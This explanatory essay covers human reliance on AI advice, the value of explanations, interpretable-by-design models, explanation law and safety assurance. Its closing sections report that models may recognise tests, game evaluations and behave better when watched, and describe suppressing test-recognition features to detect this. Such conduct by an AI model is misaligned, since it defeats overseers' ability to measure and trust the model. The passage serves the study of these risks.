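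Calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose a nurse at the clinic sorts 100 messages alone, then sees the language model's answers, 80 of which are right, and may change her own.

| | Nurse follows the model | Nurse overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 75 (correct reliance) | 5 (under-reliance) |
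| Model wrong | 14 (over-reliance) | 6 (correct overruling) |

She ends up right on 81 messages. A nurse who copied every answer would be right on 80, so accuracy alone can hide over-reliance.

Even the 75 in the table flatters her, because she may have reached many of those answers before she saw the model's. Two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 count only the cases where the advice could have made a difference. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives them as

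relative AI reliance = (person starts wrong, model is right, person ends right) ÷ (person starts wrong, model is right)

relative self-reliance = (person starts right, model is wrong, person ends right) ÷ (person starts right, model is wrong)

If the nurse started with the right answer on 60 of the 80 messages that the model got right, and kept it each time, she switched to the right answer on 15 of the remaining 20, or 75 per cent. If she started with the right answer on 12 of the 20 messages that the model got wrong, she kept it on six, or 50 per cent.

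### A fluent explanation or a probability

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students, who earned money for every correct answer.

In the first study, 27 students worked on visual puzzles that required choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, or a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. After the students saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, but their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy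 did not improve, at 48.8 per cent.

In their second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles. One group worked without the AI. The others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for every option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They counted a recovery when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

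The third experiment used the same design but had no group working alone. It involved 80 students and ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers.

| Task and support | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
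| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The 57.0 per cent follows from the other two figures in its row, as 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2.

The contrast between 16.2 and 37.5 per cent attracted the most attention. Each group had 20 students who each faced four wrong answers, so the figures represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The test across the four groups with AI support gave p = .055, which is just above the usual cut-off of .05. This means that if the type of support made no difference, gaps at least this large would still appear in about 5.5 per cent of such experiments. The two figures are also the lowest and highest of the four groups, and picking out the extremes exaggerates a difference. In addition, Claude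 wrote the explanations while DCNet supplied the probabilities, so the two groups had to catch the mistakes of different systems. The result does not establish whether probabilities work better, but it is a good reason to run a larger experiment, since one with groups of 20 can easily miss a real effect.

The first version of the paper drew a stronger conclusion. In its abstract, Cohen and colleagues described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. They wrote that probabilities, and a policy of automating only the confident cases, did significantly better than explanations on the puzzles. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a revision in August 2026 changed the title and removed the word "persuasion". The revised paper reports that accuracy and recovery on the puzzles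 did not differ significantly among the types of support, and concludes that the best type depends on the task.

That conclusion rests mainly on the logic questions. The language model's explanations led to by far the highest accuracy on these questions, and the students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's own 60 per cent. The evidence on recovery is less clear, because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Even in this group, students corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

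### Radiologists, law students and judges of proposals

Explanations also helped in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) describe in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

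Spitzer and colleagues infer that the reasoning helped doctors to spot errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the top diagnosis on the list 80.0 per cent of the time and the diagnosis with reasoning 30.4 per cent of the time. They followed a wrong diagnosis with almost no explanation 30.6 per cent of the time, so adding the reasoning made them no better at resisting a bad diagnosis. Part of the reasoning format's advantage came from GPT-4 being more accurate when asked to reason (80 per cent of cases) than when asked only for a diagnosis (75 per cent). The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for this, but disappeared when the team kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed many of the cases where help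 mattered most.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of explanation. They had 66 law students check whether debt cases in which the defendant had not responded met seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. Half the reviews came from students who also saw an AI's verdict on each requirement, with quotations highlighted in the case file. A program had located every quotation in the original documents, so the AI could not show an invented one.

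The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9 per cent less time on each requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they accepted a few that unassisted students avoided. No group saw the verdicts without quotations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the quotations and how much from the verdicts.

Explanations written as persuasive prose did worse in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 proposals in a health innovation competition. AI recommendations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further. *AI explanations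 may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the explanations mainly increased agreement with advice to reject, so people turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

Radiologists show a similar pattern when the quality of the written explanations varies. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases. With better explanations, readers were less likely to reject correct suggestions, but their odds of accepting a wrong one were 1.71 times as high. A reader who would otherwise accept 30 per cent of wrong suggestions would then accept about 42 per cent. Expertise reduced those odds by almost half. The study did not assign good and bad explanations at random, so the cases that produce a convincing explanation may also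 be the ones where the wrong diagnosis is tempting.

An explanation can therefore improve accuracy without helping anyone to recognise an error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The rate at which they corrected wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, these changes improve overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than a third of the time, since

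share right × 4.7 > share wrong × 2.3

when the share right exceeds 2.3 ÷ 7.0, or 33 per cent. An experiment with a fairly accurate AI will then report that explanations help, even though people have only become more willing to agree.

### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI's answer is only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the answer also shows the route, the person can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall.

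They sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In all five where it did, people with AI support outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Of the other 24, people with AI support outperformed both in only three, and in those three they gained the same benefit from seeing the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation.

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the comparisons after the results were known. One of the explanations they marked as not allowing a check was for logical reasoning. It came from the study that supplied Cohen and colleagues' expert explanations. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT-5's explanations for the same kind of question were the most useful. Whether an explanation can be checked seems to depend on how it is written as well as on the task, which makes the theory harder to apply in advance.

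A simple calculation shows why the cost matters. Let r be the time it takes to redo the task, c the time it takes to check the explanation, and e the share of answers that are wrong. Assume that the check always works and that a person redoes the task whenever it fails. Checking is then quicker on average than redoing everything if

c + e·r < r, or c < (1 − e)·r

Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to assess a message, and the model is wrong on one message in ten. If checking the model's answer takes one minute, the doctor spends an average of 1.5 minutes per message, including the time to reassess the ones the model got wrong. If checking takes 4.6 minutes, the average is 5.1, and the doctor would save time by ignoring the model.

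The doctor can also accept every answer without checking. If a mistake is as bad as losing L minutes, checking is better only when c + e·r < e·L. With a one-minute check and an error in one message in 100, L has to exceed 105 minutes. A missed heart attack is far worse than that, but a tired doctor who has seen 99 correct answers may not feel that checking is worth the minute. People do appear to weigh such trade-offs. SmarterArticles summarises five maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all changed how much people over-relied on the AI.

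People may also have reasons to avoid explanations. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants reviewed loan requests with AI advice. They often declined to see why the AI had rated a borrower as risky, especially when their bonus depended on repayment, even though the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender affected the rating.

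Written explanations may have helped with logic questions and not with puzzles because the logic explanations were easier to check. A student can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument itself, but has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest this, but note that the AI model and the quality of the explanations also changed with the task. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence from a single task, in which 308 people answered factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, whereas links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

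The law students' results also fit this pattern. They saved the most time on requirements that involve searching many pages for one fact, which they could check in seconds when given a quotation. They saved less time on the chain of ownership of the debt, which takes more reasoning, and that saving could have been due to chance.

### What the explanation leaves out

Some answers have no short proof. A quotation can prove that a file contains a payment date, but proving that no other page contradicts that date requires searching the whole file.

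A faithful explanation can be hard to check if it is incomplete. Suppose a patient reports chest pain and sweating and adds that the pain gets worse when he lifts his arm. The language model answers "wait", and the explanation correctly lists the arm movement as the strongest influence. The doctor finds the remark in the message, knows that such pain often comes from a muscle, and agrees. The explanation omits the fact that the model gave no weight to the sweating. To discover this, the doctor has to read the message as if there were no explanation, so checking the answer takes as much work as the task itself.

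Fok and Weld argue that fidelity is largely irrelevant to decisions about single cases. This seems right when the explanation contains independent evidence for the answer. A drawn route, for example, is valid however the AI found it. The argument is less convincing when the explanation exposes a bad reason. If a faithful explanation shows that the model answers "wait" because the patient is under 40, a doctor has good grounds to overrule it. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen, but consider it the best case.

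Most of these experiments used explanations that a language model wrote, and did not measure whether the text matched how the model had reached its answer. Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiments come closest to testing a faithful, partial explanation. They made a heatmap by covering one small square of the image at a time and recording how much DCNet's score for its answer changed. The map shows real effects on the network, but it omits effects that depend on several regions together and does not show how the network interpreted each region. Students who saw the heatmap were not measurably more accurate than those who saw only the answer.

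Spitzer and colleagues think the radiologists' list of five diagnoses created an "illusion of completeness", so that doctors stopped considering diagnoses that were not on it. They base this on older research into how people judge diagrams with missing branches, and did not test it separately. If they are right, a tidy attribution graph could have the same effect on someone who does not see how much of the influence passed through error terms.

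Stating the limits, such as how uncertain the AI is, changes how much people rely on its predictions, but it improves decisions only if the AI is wrong more often when its certainty is low. In the fact-checking experiment, people used the AI's prediction 62.6 per cent of the time when it came with high certainty and 46.5 per cent when it came with low certainty. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw these probabilities did no better than those who saw the answer alone. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect on calibrated reliance. They list two more demanding measures as helpful, which are making people think before they see the advice and giving them a second opinion.

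Software can also act on the AI's uncertainty. Using puzzle answers they had already collected, Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a policy that takes the AI's answer when its top probability is well ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for the students who saw the probabilities, though nobody has tried the policy on new students. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested a related idea by withholding the AI's uncertain predictions from clinicians. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63 per cent of the time without its predictions, 53 per cent with all of them and 62 per cent with the uncertain ones withheld. But withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more conditions that were present.

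In all these cases, the stated uncertainty was about the answer. A warning about the explanation, such as "this rule covers 40 per cent of messages", applies equally to every message, so it does not help a doctor decide which answers to question. A notice that a particular message falls outside the range in which the engineer tested the rule would be more useful. The clinic would still have to test how staff respond, since they might take a missing explanation as a sign that nothing is wrong.

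## What a partial explanation can justify in high-stakes use

An explanation of the language model that is too weak for one purpose can be good enough for another. At the clinic, a patient may want grounds to challenge one answer, and a manager may want to let the program handle certain messages on its own. An engineer may want to report a fault, and an inspector may want to know whether the whole system is safe.

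| Claim | Fidelity needed | Coverage needed | Truth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This decision can be contested | The stated reason really changed this answer | One message | None, since a bad reason is grounds for complaint |
| This class of cases is safe to automate | Little, if the answers themselves pass tests | The whole class, fixed before testing | The answers are right often enough for the harm at stake |
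| This fault has been found | A match on the failing cases, and interventions to establish the cause | A few cases | The right answers for those cases |
| This system is safe overall | Internal steps as well as answers | Every situation that could lead to serious harm | The right behaviour in all of those situations |

### One clinic and four claims

The language model marked the 34-year-old's message "wait", and the engineer's rule attributes this to his age. If changing "34" to "64" reliably changes the answer to "urgent", the patient can object that his age outweighed his sweating. He needs the rule to give the real reason for his own answer, even if it doesn't fit anyone else's message. If the real reason was his casual writing, the clinic could correct for age and still give the same answer to the next young man who writes that way.

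A rule can closely match the language model and still give wrong answers, so a close match does not justify automation. The under-40 rule matched the language model closely, but the clinicians marked 240 of its 400 messages "urgent", so the clinic should not automate them. The rule for patients over 60 with sweating and pain in the left arm was right eight times out of eight. This is weak evidence, because a rule that fails 31 per cent of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of getting eight in a row right. The clinic might accept the rule anyway, since a wrong "urgent" leads only to an unnecessary appointment. A wrong "wait" can be fatal, so automating that answer would require far more testing. The clinic would need about 30,000 test messages without a miss to be 95 per cent confident of missing no more than one emergency in 10,000 messages.

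Knowing why the language model responds as it does can still help here, because tests cover only the kinds of message the clinic has already received. Suppose the language model handles repeat prescriptions correctly because the clinic's web form puts a standard heading on them. An engineer who discovers this knows to repeat the tests before anyone redesigns the form.

Very little coverage is enough to establish a fault. The language model answered "wait" to at least 220 of the 240 urgent messages from patients under 40. Reporting this fault requires no explanation, but finding its cause does. Suppose the engineer changes the age to 64 in 220 of the messages answered "wait", and 180 of the answers become "urgent". Age then accounts for 180 of the failures, and something else must account for the other 40. If only five answers had changed, the fault would still exist, but the engineer would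 have been wrong to blame age.

Such a mistake may have occurred in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can use that correlation to predict the scores from race even if the program never receives it. (This leaves open whether the scores are fair to Black defendants, which depends on more than the list of inputs.)

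An extracted rule describes a mechanism that exists, but a system is safe overall only if it has no dangerous mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses claims of overall safety as something that the study of networks' internals could one day support. The clinic's rules fall far short of supporting such a claim. They leave 430 of the 1,000 chest-pain messages uncovered, and the model's handling of those messages could have a worse fault than the one about age.

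### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable by design, meaning models restricted from the outset to a form that people in the field can follow. She would therefore not explain the clinic's language model after the fact. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it.

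This argument is stronger for a patient who wants to contest a decision than for an engineer looking for faults. The patient gets one explanation and cannot tell whether it is a bad one, while the engineer can test each suspicion before acting on it. Rudin comes close to accepting this when she describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine, not the patient's health. She writes that even an added explanation would have exposed the problem.

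She also argues that readable models often lose no accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a three-rule model performed about as well:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

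In all other cases the model predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS can prove that no other rule list has a lower total of error rate and length penalty, and on the Florida data this took less than a minute.

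A short list of inputs also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

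Most of her evidence comes from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age and number of offences. A patient's message is free text, and someone has to turn "feeling clammy" into "sweating" before a short list of rules can use it. The clinic could use the language model only for that step, ask the patient to confirm the extracted facts, and let a published points system decide. Doctors already use hundreds of such systems. The decision would be readable, and the patient could check the output of the only opaque step in seconds. But the points system would ignore everything not on its list, so the clinic would have to measure how many emergencies it misses that the language model would have caught.

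### Reliability without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that insisting on readable models can harm patients. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out his argument before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not sure why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. If an opaque model misses 20 of every 1,000 heart attacks and a readable one misses 30, someone who prefers the readable one has to identify a benefit that outweighs the ten additional missed heart attacks.

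Medicine also has a history of convincing explanations that were false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong.

However, a pneumonia study that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015 shows what tests on past records can miss. In the study's records, patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records would correctly predict a low risk of death for them, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would send home some of the patients in most danger. Hospitals should test a model on the decision it will influence, but here that test would have endangered patients. Anyone could see the problem without such a test by reading an understandable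 model trained on the same records.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems have a place in medicine. Their main reply is that an accurate answer helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and doctors may avoid a system they don't understand. Suppose doctors are right 80 per cent of the time by themselves, and those who use a system always follow it. An opaque system that is right 95 per cent of the time, but that only half of them use, gives

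0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5 per cent correct

A readable system that is right 92 per cent of the time, and that nine in ten of them use, gives

0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.8 per cent correct

So the less accurate system can lead to more correct decisions, but this depends on how doctors behave, which a hospital would have to measure. Higher use is not always a benefit, because the reliance experiments found that explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice too. Patients may also see the matter differently from doctors. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields.

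Hatherley and colleagues do not think explanations added afterwards settle the dispute, because they only approximate the system and it may be unclear why anyone should believe them. Highlighting part of a breast scan gives a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to change her mind. An explanation written for an engineer is also of little use to a doctor, and one simple enough for a patient may tell the doctor nothing new.

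They also distinguish explaining a judgement from justifying it. An explanation must faithfully describe how the system reached the judgement, while a justification must give true reasons to think the judgement is good. The doctor deciding about the 34-year-old mainly needs a justification, such as the medical evidence for treating chest pain with sweating as an emergency. The inspector who wants to know why the program answered "wait" needs an explanation. When the program is wrong, one text can rarely serve both purposes, because a faithful account of how it reached a bad decision does not justify that decision.

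### Acting only on checked cases

The clinic could avoid an all-or-nothing choice by using the language model only for classes of message that somebody has checked, and sending the rest to a nurse. If c is the share of messages in the checked classes, then

total error = c × (program's error on checked classes) + (1 − c) × (nurses' error on the rest)

Suppose c is 0.3, the program gets about 1 per cent of the checked messages wrong, and nurses working without it get about 4 per cent of all messages wrong. Putting 4 per cent into the formula gives a total error of 3.1 per cent, but this assumes that the nurses' overall error rate also applies to the remaining messages. The messages that are easiest to check are often the easiest to answer. If nurses also get only 1 per cent of those wrong, their error on the remaining messages must be about 5.3 per cent, and the total stays at 4 per cent.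 The policy then saves time but makes patients safer only if the nurses spend that time on the harder messages.

The clinic also has to check how messages get into a class. A patient's record reliably shows whether she is over 60, but a person or a model has to find "sweating" in her message. If the language model does this, its reading mistakes could let the wrong messages skip human review, even if every later step has been carefully tested.

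Messages also change over time, so the clinic would have to keep checking. One way is to send one in 20 of the covered messages to a nurse who does not see the program's answer. Suppose a new fault affects 2 per cent of covered messages and the nurse always recognises it. The clinic would need about 3,000 covered messages to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault at least once. At 50 covered messages a day, that takes about two months, during which the program gives about 60 wrong answers. A larger sample would find the fault sooner but would use more of the time that automation was supposed to save.

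### Using the extracted rules instead of the model

If the extracted rules are good enough, the clinic could run the rules and switch the language model off. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a similar plan for powerful AI. Tools for studying networks would convert the knowledge and algorithms a network has learned into ordinary code. Language models would help write the code and, eventually, proofs that it is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro want these proofs to hold even against a superintelligent adversary, and they expect no loss of performance if the code replicates what the network does.

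Once the rules make the decisions, safety no longer depends on whether they describe the language model correctly. The clinic's sweating rule often disagrees with the model, so it explains the model poorly, but it is medically sound and therefore a promising replacement. The under-40 rule would be dangerous as a replacement, even though it is a good explanation of the model.

To perform as well as the network, however, the code must match it wherever the network is correct, because patients lose anything the network got right that the code leaves out. The sweating rule gives no answer for 700 of the 1,000 chest-pain messages, so the clinic would need other rules, or people, to handle those.

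A proof also covers only what somebody has stated exactly. A computer can verify that a program marks every record containing both "chest pain" and "sweating" as "urgent", but not that this is good medicine, or that "feeling clammy" became "sweating" in the record. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* described formal verification of large, general systems as well beyond the field's methods, which had produced results only for toy models such as the network that picks the largest number. The survey adds that AI agents act in environments that may be too complex to describe formally. Better automated theorem provers make proofs easier to find, but someone still has to specify what "safe" means for a patient with chest pain.

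Rudin could accept this plan for the clinic, because rules that run in place of the network are themselves an interpretable model. The clinic would then test the rules directly and would not trust them more because they came from a language model.

### What laws and regulators require

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. Atakishiyev and colleagues say a legal "right to explanation" first appeared in this regulation. Rudin points out that it is unclear whether such an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

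The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for emergency patient triage and credit scoring, to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. People can also ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. A clinic could probably give such an explanation without recovering any of the model's internal steps. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

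A 2016 US law exempts software that gives doctors recommendations from regulation as a medical device only if, among other things, doctors can independently review the basis for the recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration applies this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software. A program that answers "wait" without a professional's involvement would not qualify for the exemption.

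American lenders face a clearer requirement for fidelity. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit and states its reasons must give the specific, principal ones. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The bureau's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A surrogate might predict a lender's refusals well but identify high debt as the reason when the lender's model relied on short employment. A notice based on that surrogate would give the applicant the wrong reason.

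Some lenders might prefer to tell applicants what would have changed the decision, for example that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin doubts this is enough. The smallest change may differ from person to person, since one applicant may find it easier to reduce a debt and another to earn more. The lender may also need to weigh facts the model never received, and a single suggested change does not show how much those facts should count. Organisations can design after-the-fact explanations to mislead, so an explanation from the party under scrutiny needs an independent check.

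### Assurance for a whole system

These rules mostly concern single decisions and the people who review them. AI companies' risk reports address the larger question of whether a system is safe overall. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that conflict with what people intended. The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Others concern how far safeguards would limit the harm.

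METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

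A rough formula shows why evidence about capabilities can support this conclusion even when little is known about a model's aims:

chance of catastrophe = (chance that the model tries) × (chance that it is capable enough, if it tries) × (chance that safeguards fail, if it is)

Suppose tests show that the middle of the three chances is at most one in 1,000. Their product is then at most 0.1 per cent, even if the other two are 1. If the middle chance rises to one in five for a later model, the same reasoning shows only that the product is at most 20 per cent. The company would then need good evidence about the model's aims or its safeguards, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

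Models may already be approaching that point. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then. METR based this second review on extensive non-public data, while the lighter October review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

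Better tests will not remove the problem of coverage because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges, nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Each can miss something, because models may recognise a test, monitors may overlook bad behaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still informative. Cotra (2026) is more pessimistic in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and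 that good scores may only show that training taught the models to game the tests.

A partial explanation could help an analyst check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. If she finds features that respond when the model recognises a test, she can suppress them and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more, that would be a serious warning, although she would have to check that suppressing other features of similar strength does not have the same effect. If its behaviour does not change, that would be weaker evidence of safety, because the model might also recognise tests through features she has not found.
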